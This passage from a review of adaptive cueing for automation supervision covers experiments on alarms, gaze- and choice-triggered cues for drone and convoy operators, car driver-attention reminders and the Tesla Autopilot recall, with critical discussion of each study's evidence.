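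Some of the extra effort was probably useful. When the fog thickened, drivers with the display looked at the road more and at the tablet less, while the others did not significantly change how they divided their attention. At the takeover, the minimum time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds with the display and 1.6 seconds without it. The questionnaire could not separate the effort of watching the display from the effort of supervising the car properly. Kunze and colleagues also compared the display with no display, rather than with an adaptive cue, so their experiment does not show that an adaptive cue would have taken less effort.

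The effort seems to depend on the design. In a doctoral thesis, Kunze (2019) replaced the heartbeat with a display that drivers could read with their peripheral vision. Drivers made fewer monitoring glances and reported less effort while still receiving uncertainty information.

*Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020), the other cited study, gives the claim less support. It assumes that too much transparency can overwhelm people, then presents a model for choosing how much to show a driver from moment to moment. A related model in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) infers workload from response time rather than from people's own ratings. But slow responses can also come from careful checking, which a designer would want to encourage.

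The direct evidence in these two citations therefore comes mainly from one workload scale in one experiment. The larger vehicle study found that a more detailed display lowered workload. The results are compatible because the tasks differed. The students' display appeared beside a decision they had to make anyway and made that decision easier. The heartbeat could change at any time while the drivers were busy with something else, so they had to keep looking back at it. A constant cue probably adds monitoring load mainly when people have to check it repeatedly to notice a change.

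### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm saves people from checking repeatedly, but when failures are rare, most of its alerts can be false. Suppose an automated system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and the alarm goes off for 90 percent of the wrong outputs and 10 percent of the correct ones. It then goes off correctly 18 times and falsely 98 times, so only about 16 percent of its alerts are right.

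In general, if *r* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the cue catches and *f* the share of correct outputs on which it fires, the share of cues that are right is

*rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Catching more errors hardly changes how often the cue is right. Even if it caught all 20 wrong outputs, it would be right only 17 percent of the time. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the original cue fired on 1 percent of the correct outputs instead of 10 percent, it would be right about 65 percent of the time. The cue is also right less often as the automation improves. If only five outputs in 1,000 were wrong, the original cue would be right about 4 percent of the time.

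People who find that most alarms are false may stop responding to them, a form of disuse that researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In the example with 20 wrong outputs, someone who began responding to only 16 percent of the cues, to match the share that were correct, would catch about three of the 20.

Yet ignoring a cue that is usually wrong can be a mistake. In the earlier illustration of when to check, a missed failure lost 50 points and a check lost one. An output with a cue has a 0.155 chance of being wrong, so skipping the check loses about 7.8 points on average. Only two of the 884 outputs without a cue are wrong, so skipping a check on one of these loses about 0.1 points on average. The best policy is to check every output that has a cue and none of the others. Ignoring the cues makes sense only if a check loses more than about 7.8 points, which might be true for someone with urgent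 work.

The effect of such a cue on workload depends on how many outputs the person used to check. Someone who checked all 1,000 now has only 116 to check, while someone who checked none now has 116 interruptions, most of them pointless. An experiment could therefore find that the same cue raised or lowered workload, depending on who took part.

Graded alarms might reduce the problem. Instead of a single warning, they have intermediate levels such as "potentially too high", so people can reserve their fastest response for the most likely failures. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Wiczorek, Manzey and others in which people performed better with graded alarms than with simple ones. They also cite Bartlett and McCarley, who found no benefit from graded information when people judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that a second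 task may explain the difference, since the participants who benefited had other work to do and less time to check. If so, information about likelihood is most useful to busy people, and experiments with only one task will tend to underestimate its value.

### Marking fewer items

Designers can also use fewer cues by marking only what matters. Frame and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Simulated Recognition Aids for Human Sensemaking in Applied Surveillance Scenarios*, tested this with novices and intelligence analysts, who watched simulated overhead videos of compounds. Small globes appeared either above every person and vehicle, as the military system Project Maven would mark them, or only above the elements essential for understanding events.

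Marking only the essential elements helped people identify them, but marking every person and vehicle did not. When everything is marked, the marks don't help people choose where to look. They may also hinder people. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) cites studies in which highly noticeable cues annoyed people or made them perform worse.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how well a real selective aid would work, because the researchers chose the essential elements themselves. Real software would have to infer them and would sometimes mark the wrong ones. The selective globes were both fewer and more relevant, so the experiment cannot show how much each difference contributed. Neither kind of marking improved sensemaking, the ability to work out what the events meant as a whole, so people could find the important pieces more easily and still fail to put them together.

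A selective cue also gives people a reason to draw conclusions from what it leaves unmarked. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, model an algorithm that shows a person a few features of a complicated case. A "sophisticated" person takes into account how the algorithm chose those features, while a "naive" one considers only the features themselves. With the videos, a sophisticated analyst would infer that an unmarked vehicle was probably unimportant, while a naive one would infer nothing from the missing mark. The sophisticated inference saves time when the aid is accurate, but an analyst who relies on it too heavily will make an omission error when the aid has overlooked something.

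The cues marked fewer items but were not adaptive, because the selection depended on the scene and not on the analyst. A globe marked an essential element even if the analyst had already noticed it. An adaptive cue would need information about the analyst, for example from an eye tracker, so that it could mark an element only after the analyst had overlooked it.

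## Cues triggered by events and by where a person looks

Eye tracking is only one way to detect that a person needs a cue. The choice of trigger determines which failures the cue can prevent.

### Kinds of trigger

*Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, 2013) lists five kinds of trigger for adaptive automation, which changes what it does to suit its user's needs. Designers can use the same triggers for cues.

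| Trigger | What the system has to measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | The state of the task | A drone's path crosses a danger zone |
| Performance | The person's speed or accuracy, and a standard to compare it with | A pilot's tracking error exceeds a limit |
| Physiology | Brain activity, heart rate, pupil size or blinking | A pilot's brain activity suggests overload |
| Model of the operator | Whatever the model needs to predict the person's next actions | A model predicts that an operator will reach a task too late |
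| Combination | Two or more of the above | A drone's path crosses a danger zone and the operator has not looked at it |

Critical events are the simplest trigger because the system needs no information about the person. For the same reason, a cue triggered only by events is constant rather than adaptive.

A performance trigger, like the one in the US Army study by Ranes and colleagues, depends on the person, but it activates only after their work has got worse. It is less useful when the person is supervising automation, because until something fails, someone who has stopped checking performs as well as someone who checks constantly.

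Physiological triggers could give an earlier warning. Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021) write in *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* that a person's workload can change greatly within seconds, so adaptive automation needs a real-time measure of their spare capacity. *Understanding Mental Workload in UAV Operators* (Cambridge University Press) describes a review of 26 eye-tracking publications in which researchers used gaze patterns, pupil size and blink rate to identify moments of high load. But factors other than workload also affect these signals, and the signals differ from person to person.

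People have proposed such systems much more often than they have tested them. For *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) searched four databases for work from the previous ten years and found 133 relevant papers among 2,555 results. Only 13 of these used adaptive automation. Most of the others were literature reviews, design specifications or philosophical papers.

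A designer could avoid the problem of triggers by letting people ask for help themselves, which Vogl and colleagues call adaptable automation. They object that deciding when to ask gives another task to a pilot who may already have too many. Adaptable automation also does not help someone who has not noticed that anything is wrong.

A trigger could make the machine take over or just show the person where to look. Gartenberg and colleagues chose the second option, a cue, because higher degrees of automation can make people less aware of the situation and more complacent.

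### The dynamic model of operator overload

Their cue combined a critical event with a model of the operator. The model grew out of research on *fan-out*, the largest number of vehicles that one person can control at once. In its simplest form, fan-out depends on the neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can safely go without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to deal with it:

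fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time.

If each vehicle can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of it, the operator can attend to three other vehicles during those 60 seconds, so the limit is four. Later versions of this calculation also count the time vehicles spend waiting while the operator decides what to do, deals with other vehicles or fails to notice them. If each vehicle also waits ten seconds, the limit falls to three.

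Fan-out is useful for deciding how many vehicles to assign to an operator, but it cannot show when that operator is about to miss something. Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, adapted it to predict individual failures as they develop. Their model estimates the probability that an operator will let an uncrewed aircraft fly into a hazard, and it has three inputs:

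- how long the operator takes to look at the objects involved in the threat, such as the aircraft and the hazard
- how many times the operator looks at irrelevant objects
- how much time the situation allows, from when the aircraft's path first crosses the hazard to when the aircraft would reach it

The first two come from an eye tracker and the third from the simulation. An operator who has spent 15 seconds looking at other aircraft is more likely to miss the hazard than one who looked at it straight away. The system recalculates the probability of a miss every half second, and the hazard flashes blue when that probability passes a set threshold.

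The longer the system waits before giving a cue, the more evidence it has about whether the operator will act, but the less time the operator has left to respond. A low threshold produces early cues, many of them for threats the operator would have handled anyway. Raising the threshold avoids these interruptions but may make some cues come too late.

Breslow and colleagues found that the adaptive cues halved the rate of damage compared with no cues. This is good evidence that adaptive cues can help, but constant cues might have helped just as much.

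### Accurate and misplaced cues

Gartenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with the model, using a simulation in which students supervised five uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft flew themselves in straight lines towards targets on a map but did not avoid the map's 18 hazards. Every four seconds, one hazard moved to a new place. It could not appear very close to an aircraft, so at the aircraft's fixed speed the student had at least about ten seconds to react. To avoid a hazard, the student could change the aircraft's target or add a turn to its route.

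When an aircraft reached its target, the student had to open a photograph and find an object in it, such as a ship or a car. The other aircraft kept flying during the search, but the student could not control them. Students could therefore miss a hazard either because they were busy with a photograph or because they were not watching the map.

In the first experiment, the researchers analysed data from 22 students, who each did two ten-minute sessions. For one group, the model flashed the hazard that posed the threat. For the other, it flashed one of the 18 hazards at random, at the same kind of moment. Students with accurate cues had an average of 1.86 damage events, compared with 3.95 for those with misplaced cues, a significant difference.

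Students looked at 61 percent of the accurate cues but only 25 percent of the misplaced ones. They had apparently learned to ignore cues that were usually wrong, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. They also resolved 97 percent of the threats they looked at when the cues were accurate, compared with 87 percent when the cues were misplaced.

The experiment shows that it matters where a cue points, but not how much an accurate cue helps, because misplaced cues may do harm by drawing attention to the wrong part of the map. A comparison group with no cues would have separated the benefit of accurate cues from any harm caused by misplaced ones.

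### An adaptive cue against a constant cue

The second experiment is one of the most direct tests of an adaptive cue against a constant one. Both groups did the same task and saw the same blue flash on the correct hazard. In one group the hazard flashed as soon as an aircraft's path crossed it, while in the other it flashed only when the model predicted that the student would probably not act in time. Most studies compare adaptive cues with no cue, so they cannot show whether the adaptive trigger was worth the added complexity.

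The researchers analysed data from 45 students. The table shows the average results.

| Measure | Constant cue | Adaptive cue |
|---|---|---|
| Time from cue to possible damage | 40.9 s | 26.8 s |
| Looked at the threat after the cue | 90% | 85% |
| Resolved the threat after looking | 94% | 94% |
| Time from looking at the cue to acting | 7.3 s | 5.5 s |
| Times a student looked, then dealt with something else | 12.2 | 5.3 |
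| Damage events | 2.70 | 3.77 |

The adaptive cue did not reduce damage. Students with it averaged about one more damage event than those with the constant cue, though the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.31). Judging from the reported statistics, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from one fewer damage event with the adaptive cue to three more, so Gartenberg and colleagues go too far in describing the two groups' performance as the same.

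Results also varied a lot between the experiments. Students with the adaptive cue had 1.86 damage events in the first experiment and 3.77 in the second, although the cue, simulation and university were the same. The second figure is close to the one for students with misplaced cues in the first experiment. With groups of this size, chance differences between students could easily hide a moderate advantage for either cue.

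The cues differed more clearly in the kinds of error they led to. Gartenberg and colleagues distinguished *noticing errors*, in which the student never looked at the threat, *time-out errors*, in which the student looked too late to act, and *delay errors*, in which the student looked in time but turned to something else and did not return soon enough. Delay errors made up a larger share of errors with the constant cue. Noticing errors seemed to make up a larger share with the adaptive cue, but this difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07). The share of time-out errors did not differ between the cues.

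This pattern makes sense because a student who gets 41 seconds' warning can reasonably finish something else first, but then has to remember to come back. With 27 seconds' warning, there is less reason to delay, but a search through a photograph could use up much of that time. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest using two cues, an early one to ensure that people notice the threat and a later one to remind them to act. They also expect trained operators to make fewer errors of delay because they would better understand how much time they have.

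Some of the other differences in the table are harder to interpret because the two cues applied to different sets of threats. The constant cue marked every threat, including those a student would have handled without help, while the adaptive cue marked only those a student seemed likely to miss. We would therefore expect students to respond to a smaller share of the adaptive cues, even if both cues were equally noticeable. Students with the constant cue may also have put off more threats partly because they saw more cues. The paper does not report how many cues each group saw.

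The adaptive cue was also more selective than the constant one and appeared later. A third group could have separated the effects of selectivity and delay by seeing a cue for every threat, but only about 27 seconds before possible damage. If that group had made as many noticing errors as the adaptive group, the delay would be the likely cause. A designer could then try a more sensitive threshold while keeping the cue selective.

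Neither experiment reported a measure of workload. The researchers used no questionnaire or secondary task, and they used the eye tracker only to see where students looked. This is a serious gap because an adaptive cue that prevents no more errors than a constant one could still be better if it interrupts people less.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the missing measure matters. Suppose that an operator would miss one threat in ten without help, and that each miss loses 50 points. A constant cue appears for every threat and prevents 95 percent of the misses, which saves 4.75 points per threat. An adaptive cue appears for only one threat in five. It catches 80 percent of the threats that the operator would have missed, but because it comes later, it prevents damage in only 85 percent of those cases, which saves 3.4 points per threat. If each cue costs *k* points in interrupted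 work, the adaptive cue is better when

3.4 − 0.2*k* > 4.75 − *k*,

which means when *k* is greater than about 1.7. The constant cue is better for an operator who can glance at a flash and carry on, and the adaptive cue is better for one who loses the thread of a difficult task. The experiment measured damage, but not *k*.

These results may also have limited relevance to overreliance. The aircraft did not malfunction, and students knew that avoiding hazards was their job, so they had no reason to trust the aircraft to do it. Their errors resemble missed automation failures in that they had too many things to watch. However, students might come to rely on the cue and stop looking for hazards until one flashes. To test this, researchers would need to make the cue occasionally fail to appear and count how many uncued hazards people then miss.

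### A three-second rule for mission commanders

A simpler trigger uses only gaze, without a model of the operator. Jei and colleagues tested one with 25 participants, most of them students with military training. Each played a mission commander protecting a convoy as it crossed hostile territory. Three simulated operators flew uncrewed aircraft to look for missiles, and the commander could stop or reroute the convoy, move the aircraft, or call in other help. The information was spread over three 70-inch screens and a touchscreen table.

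An eye tracker below the main map recorded where the commander was looking. If something important changed, such as the loss of an aircraft, and the commander did not look at the relevant area within three seconds, the system displayed a message, a change of colour or a blinking box. If the commander was already looking there, no cue appeared.

Each participant did one session with the cues and one without, in an order that varied. Twice in each session, the experimenters took the commander away to do another task, then brought them back to make a decision. The score, out of 100, depended on the convoy's remaining health (50 percent), the time taken (35 percent) and the reporting of late air strikes (15 percent).

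Overall, participants scored significantly higher with the cues (*p* = 0.013), but the improvement appeared only among those whose first session had no cues (*p* < 0.001). Those who started with the cues scored about the same in both sessions (*p* = 0.77).

Practice could produce this pattern. Suppose the cues raise a score by *C* points and having already done one session raises it by *P* points. Participants who start without cues gain *C* + *P* in their cued session, because they also have practice by then. Those who start with cues score only *C* − *P* higher with cues than without, because their uncued session benefits from practice. If that difference is about zero, *C* and *P* are about equal, so about half of the other group's improvement would have come from the cues and the rest from practice.

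Jei and colleagues suggest instead that people benefit more from the cues once they know the task. A third possibility is that people who started with the cues learned what to watch for and kept watching for it without them, which would be a lasting benefit. To avoid the problem, the researchers recommend an experiment in which each person does only one session, either with or without cues.

It is also unclear how the cues worked, since 88 percent of participants said they had not noticed them. Jei and colleagues take this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, and suggest that people may use information without being aware of it. A simpler explanation is that participants read the messages but did not recognise them as a special feature. Several said in interviews that a message about a lost aircraft had prompted them to move another one. If so, the benefit may have come from the information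 in the messages, not from their timing, and a constant cue with the same messages, which the study did not test, might have worked as well.

The position of the eye tracker created another problem. When a commander was looking at one of the other screens, the cue would appear on the map, where the commander was least likely to see it, so the researchers are now testing sound cues.

Participants did not rate their workload. Average pupil size and the time people took to make their first decision after an interruption did not differ between the sessions. These results give no sign that the cues added load, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest increase. Participants spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar when they had the cues, possibly just because the convoy was in less trouble. The researchers made 16 comparisons of eye movements, and neither of the two significant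 results would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

A gaze rule also fails to cue anyone who looks at the right place without taking in what is there, as many participants in the flight simulations did. The most widely used gaze-triggered cues, which are in cars, have the same weakness.

### Attention reminders in cars

Many new cars can steer within a lane and keep a set distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. These cars use *attention reminders*, adaptive cues that appear when a sensor detects signs that the driver has stopped paying attention.

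Some driver-monitoring systems measure the small turning force that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel, and treat its absence as a sign of inattention. Others use a camera to track the direction of the driver's head or eyes. Cameras come closer to measuring attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone.

If the driver does not respond, the reminders escalate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers, set out a standard for this in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). The car should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within ten seconds of the driver looking away or letting go. Before 20 seconds, it should add a third kind of alert or start to slow down. By 35 seconds, it should be slowing down in any case. It should also call for help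 and stop the driver from using the automation again on that trip.

These limits are fairly generous. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels more than 300 metres in ten seconds and over a kilometre in 35. Even so, most of the 14 systems IIHS tested fell short. It rated one acceptable overall, two marginal and 11 poor, though these ratings also covered other safety features. The Lexus Teammate system, the quickest example IIHS describes, gave a sound and a visual alert after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16. Seven systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds.

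The tests also exposed weaknesses in the triggers. IIHS engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, and had the driver hold a foam block the size of a phone. Ford's systems alerted the driver immediately when engineers covered the camera or face, but did not detect that the driver's hands were full. BMW's system did not react to a covered camera or face, and the Mercedes-Benz had no camera for monitoring the driver. Both could detect hands off the wheel. In the detailed scores in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, four systems have the top rating for attention reminders, but none has it for driver monitoring, which triggers the reminders.

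### How drivers adapt to reminders

A test with an engineer at the wheel cannot show what happens when drivers get used to a system, so IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to volunteers for a month. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) reports on 14 people who had never used partial automation before and were given a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot.

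At the time, Autopilot's reminders depended only on a force sensor in the steering wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the car first displayed an icon, a flashing blue light and a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. The driver could stop the reminder by doing so, or by using the turn-signal stalk or a dial on the wheel. Otherwise, the alerts grew more insistent until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

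The volunteers drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Those warnings were false alarms about the driver's hands, but the driver may still have been inattentive.

Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of these ended in a lockout, 12 of them involving the same driver. The escalation rate fell by 64 percent between the first week and the fourth. A manufacturer that looked only at this figure might conclude that drivers had become more attentive.

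Other measures suggest the opposite. The rate of first reminders rose by 26 percent over the same period. Around the time of the reminders, drivers spent more time looking away from the road, doing other things and driving with both hands off the wheel. After a reminder stopped, they took their hands off the wheel again sooner than they had at first. They had learned how to satisfy the sensor, and some used this to continue other activities between reminders.

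We would expect this from people who weigh the effort of a check against its benefit. Nudging the wheel takes a moment and removes the reminder, while watching the road means giving up whatever else the driver is doing. The reminder penalises drivers for not nudging the wheel, so they learn to nudge it. Some may even have come to rely on the reminder as a timer for their next response.

But the study had no group without reminders, so it does not show that the reminders made drivers less attentive. Drivers may have become more distracted because they grew used to the automation, and they might have been even more distracted without the reminders. Fourteen drivers are also too few to show how common any of these habits are. Mueller and colleagues conclude, fairly hopefully, that because people learn a system's limits, robust safeguards could teach them safer habits.

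A second study in the same IIHS article somewhat supports the idea that familiarity was responsible. Twenty-nine volunteers drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving by hand. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which drove after Volvo had updated the steering and the attention reminders, was distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout. For that group, the researchers had also recruited people who drove more on highways, so the update did not necessarily fail.

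### Drivers who crashed while looking at the hazard

Better sensors would make it harder to satisfy the trigger without looking at the road. But *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) suggests that looking at the road is not enough. In three test-track experiments, 106 people supervised a car whose automation was highly reliable but not perfect. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the way. The automation did not respond, so the driver had to brake or steer.

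Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) still crashed into an object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent these crashes.

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. In terms of the checking inequality, the drivers' estimate of the probability of failure was close to zero after half an hour of faultless driving. A gaze trigger could not have helped them, because it would have classed them as attentive. People may behave differently on a test track, where they can assume the experimenters will keep them safe, so a smaller share might crash on a public road.

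The result also makes workload a poor explanation for these crashes, because the drivers were looking at the road and had little else to do. To help them, a cueing system would have had to correct their belief about what the car would do or detect the obstacle, and a car that could reliably detect the obstacle could also brake.

### The Tesla Autopilot recall

The largest attempt to fix attention reminders began on December 12, 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The recall followed a long investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot seemed to play a part. Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

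The remedy was a software update. According to the recall notice, as quoted by Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, the update would make visual alerts more prominent and add checks when drivers turn on the steering feature or use it away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to the feature.

Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. It cited 20 crashes involving updated cars and its own preliminary tests. Owners had to turn on part of the remedy themselves, and drivers could easily turn it off again. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when testers obscured the cabin camera, NHTSA found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Any improvement in timing therefore seems to have depended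 on the camera having a clear view of the driver.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, as having received the software update by January 2026. That figure does not measure whether drivers pay more attention. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion to its inquiry by late 2026.

Reports of inattentive drivers have continued. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a letter from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, who cited an NBC News report on 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. He asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards when something blocks the camera or when drivers use sunglasses or hats to defeat it. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson,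 2026) described three more deadly US crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, was reportedly on.

This evidence does not establish whether the new reminders reduced overreliance. The videos show that some drivers can still defeat or outlast the safeguards, but not how many do. A system that was on during a crash did not necessarily cause it, and the number of crashes depends on how far people drive with the automation. A proper test would compare crashes per mile, and the time drivers spend looking away, in the same cars before and after the update.

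## Cues triggered by how a person relies on the system

The drivers who crashed on the test track were looking at the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. An eye tracker cannot detect such an expectation, but people's choices give better evidence of it. When people can do a task by hand or leave it to a machine, leaving it suggests that they expect the machine to do better. If the machine is worse at the task, a program can treat the choice as a sign of overreliance and show a cue.

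### A rule for over-trust

Okamura and Yamada based a trigger of this kind on four quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | How the program gets it |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The system's success rate | Assumed, or estimated from its sensors and algorithms |
| *H* | The person's success rate by hand | Assumed, or estimated from trial runs and task conditions |
| *S*′ | The person's estimate of *S*, which is their trust | Not observed |
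| *H*′ | The person's estimate of *H*, which is their self-confidence | Not observed |

By their definition, a person over-trusts the system when

*S*′ > *H*′ and *H* > *S*.

A person over-trusts the system when they expect it to outperform them but would do better by hand (*S*′ > *H*′ and *H* > *S*). Under-trust is the reverse (*S*′ < *H*′ and *H* < *S*). The program cannot observe the person's expectations, *S*′ and *H*′, but it can record which option they choose. If they choose the automatic option, the program infers that *S*′ is greater than *H*′.

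The inference can attribute a poor choice to the wrong belief. Suppose the system succeeds 50 percent of the time and the person 75 percent. Someone who correctly estimates the system's success rate at 50 percent but their own at only 40 will choose the system, and the rule will classify this as over-trust, although the problem is low self-confidence. Someone who estimates the system's rate at 65 percent and their own at 70 overestimates the system but still works by hand, so the rule detects nothing. The rule is therefore better at detecting poor choices than poorly calibrated trust.

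The program shows a cue when the person picks the automatic option while it is the worse one, and also did so in at least one of the previous two choices. It never shows a cue before the third choice. The table shows five choices by one person, with the system at 50 percent and the person at 75 percent throughout.

| Choice | Option picked | Poor choice in the previous two? | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
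| 1 | Manual | No earlier choices | No |
| 2 | Automatic | No | No |
| 3 | Automatic | Yes, choice 2 | Yes |
| 4 | Manual | Yes, choices 2 and 3 | No |
| 5 | Automatic | Yes, choice 3 | Yes |

The person gets no cue at choice 4 because working by hand was the better option. But earlier choices still count after one good choice, so the cue comes back when the person returns to the automatic option at choice 5.

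An isolated lapse usually does not trigger a cue. If someone picks the worse option at random with probability *q*, the chance of a cue on any later choice is *q*(1 − (1 − *q*)²). This is about 2 percent for someone who picks it one time in ten, 38 percent for someone who picks it half the time, and 89 percent for someone who picks it nine times in ten. People who rely heavily on the system therefore see the cue almost as often as they would if it appeared on every poor choice.

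### Inspecting roads with a drone

Okamura and Yamada tested the trigger in an online simulation in which people flew a drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could let the drone inspect the road automatically or examine a photograph themselves. The automatic inspection was 90 percent accurate in good weather, but its accuracy fell to 50 percent when a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints. The researchers had told participants that people who examined the photographs themselves were right about 75 percent of the time.

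The analysis covers 116 people in five groups. One group received no cues, while each of the others received a different kind: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a picture of a drone with cartoon eyes, or the written message "This choice might not be a good idea." The cue came just after the person pressed the button for automatic inspection, so it could affect only later choices.

The table compares the six good-weather checkpoints with six storm checkpoints that came after the cues began. Sensitivity, or *d*′, measures how well people and the drone together distinguished potholes from undamaged road. A *d*′ of zero is no better than guessing.

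| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Sensitivity, storm | Correct, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |

Only the written message significantly improved detection compared with no cue, raising sensitivity from 0.38 to 0.92 (*p* = 0.04). Okamura and Yamada suggest it worked best because it mentioned the person's choice, while the other cues only signalled that something was wrong.

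The share of correct inspections did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants got about 86 percent right by hand in the storm. If that figure applied to every group, the difference in choices alone would produce about 73 percent correct with the written message and 58 percent without a cue, close to the measured results. The gain in accuracy may well be real but too small for an experiment of this size to confirm. The sensitivity result is also less certain than it looks. Only about a third of checkpoints had potholes, so each person's score for the storm depends on roughly two checkpoints with potholes.

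Every group, including the one without cues, had a constant on-screen indicator of the automatic inspection's reliability, so the experiment tested an adaptive cue added to a constant one. The results are good evidence that the indicator alone was not enough, but they do not show that the adaptive timing mattered. The written message told people more directly what to change, and it might have worked just as well if it had appeared after every automatic choice in the storm.

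The researchers excluded 78 of the 194 people who began, because those people flew the drone off course and ran out of time. This left groups of 18 to 29 people. If some cues made people more likely to fly off course, the groups may no longer have been comparable.

The rule also doesn't account for time limits. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. The researchers estimated that flying to a checkpoint took 10 seconds, an automatic inspection took 10 and a manual one took 15. Inspecting every checkpoint manually would have taken 550 seconds, so participants had to use the automatic option for some of them to finish.

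In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) suggest comparing expected utilities instead of success rates to account for such burdens. Suppose a correct inspection is worth 10 points, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the extra time for a manual inspection takes away *k* points. In the storm, the automatic option is then worth 5 points on average, and the manual option is worth 7.5 − *k*. If *k* is more than 2.5, the automatic option is better, and a cue based on success rates would wrongly discourage it. Comparing utilities makes the trigger fairer to busy people, but the program needs data on how busy they are.

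### Cues for under-trust

The same paper reports a follow-up with 70 people, in which the written message also appeared when people trusted the drone too little. The weather changed after every eight checkpoints, twice in all. The automatic inspection was right 88 percent of the time in good weather and 50 percent in a storm. Beforehand, 32 other people inspected the same checkpoints by hand and got 83 percent right in good weather and 79 percent in the storm, so the automatic option was slightly better in good weather and much worse in the storm. The table shows how often participants inspected by hand.

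| Order of weather | Cues | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

When the weather first changed, both groups with cues adjusted their choices significantly, while neither group without cues did. Okamura and Yamada conclude that the cues corrected both over-trust and under-trust. But they tested each group separately and did not compare the size of the changes between groups. When a storm followed good weather, people with cues increased their manual inspections by 31 percentage points and those without cues by five. When good weather followed a storm, the decreases were 23 and 14 points, respectively. With only 14 and 21 people in these last two groups, a gap of nine points could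 easily be due to chance.

People who started in the storm inspected by hand about equally often with and without cues. This fits poorly with the claim that the cue corrects over-trust, because they still chose the drone, the much worse option, more than half the time. Perhaps the cue works mainly on people who have just seen the drone do well and have not noticed the change. The group without cues also inspected by hand far more often in its second storm than in the good weather before it, so people can learn without any cue when to rely on the drone.

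Another reason the experiment was a weak test of under-trust is that people who ignored the cue lost little accuracy. Inspecting by hand in good weather lowered the success rate by only about five points.

Both experiments involved separate decisions, but much automation runs continuously. Okamura (2020) reports in *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* that the method was also effective in a third experiment, in which people navigated a semi-autonomous drone.

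### Predicting whether a cue will help

Okamura and Yamada's trigger activates only after a person makes poor choices, regardless of the tasks involved. Someone who has just seen a system fail to read blurred text may stop trusting it with blurred text but still trust it with clear text. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) presents Pred-RC, a method designed to predict these differences in trust and show a cue before the person chooses.

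For each task, a neural network estimates the probability that the person will give the task to the AI, first if the cue appears and then if it does not. It bases these predictions on the task and on the person's earlier tasks, choices and cues. Pred-RC then measures how far each probability is from the AI's own chance of success, and shows the cue when

gap without the cue − gap with the cue > threshold.

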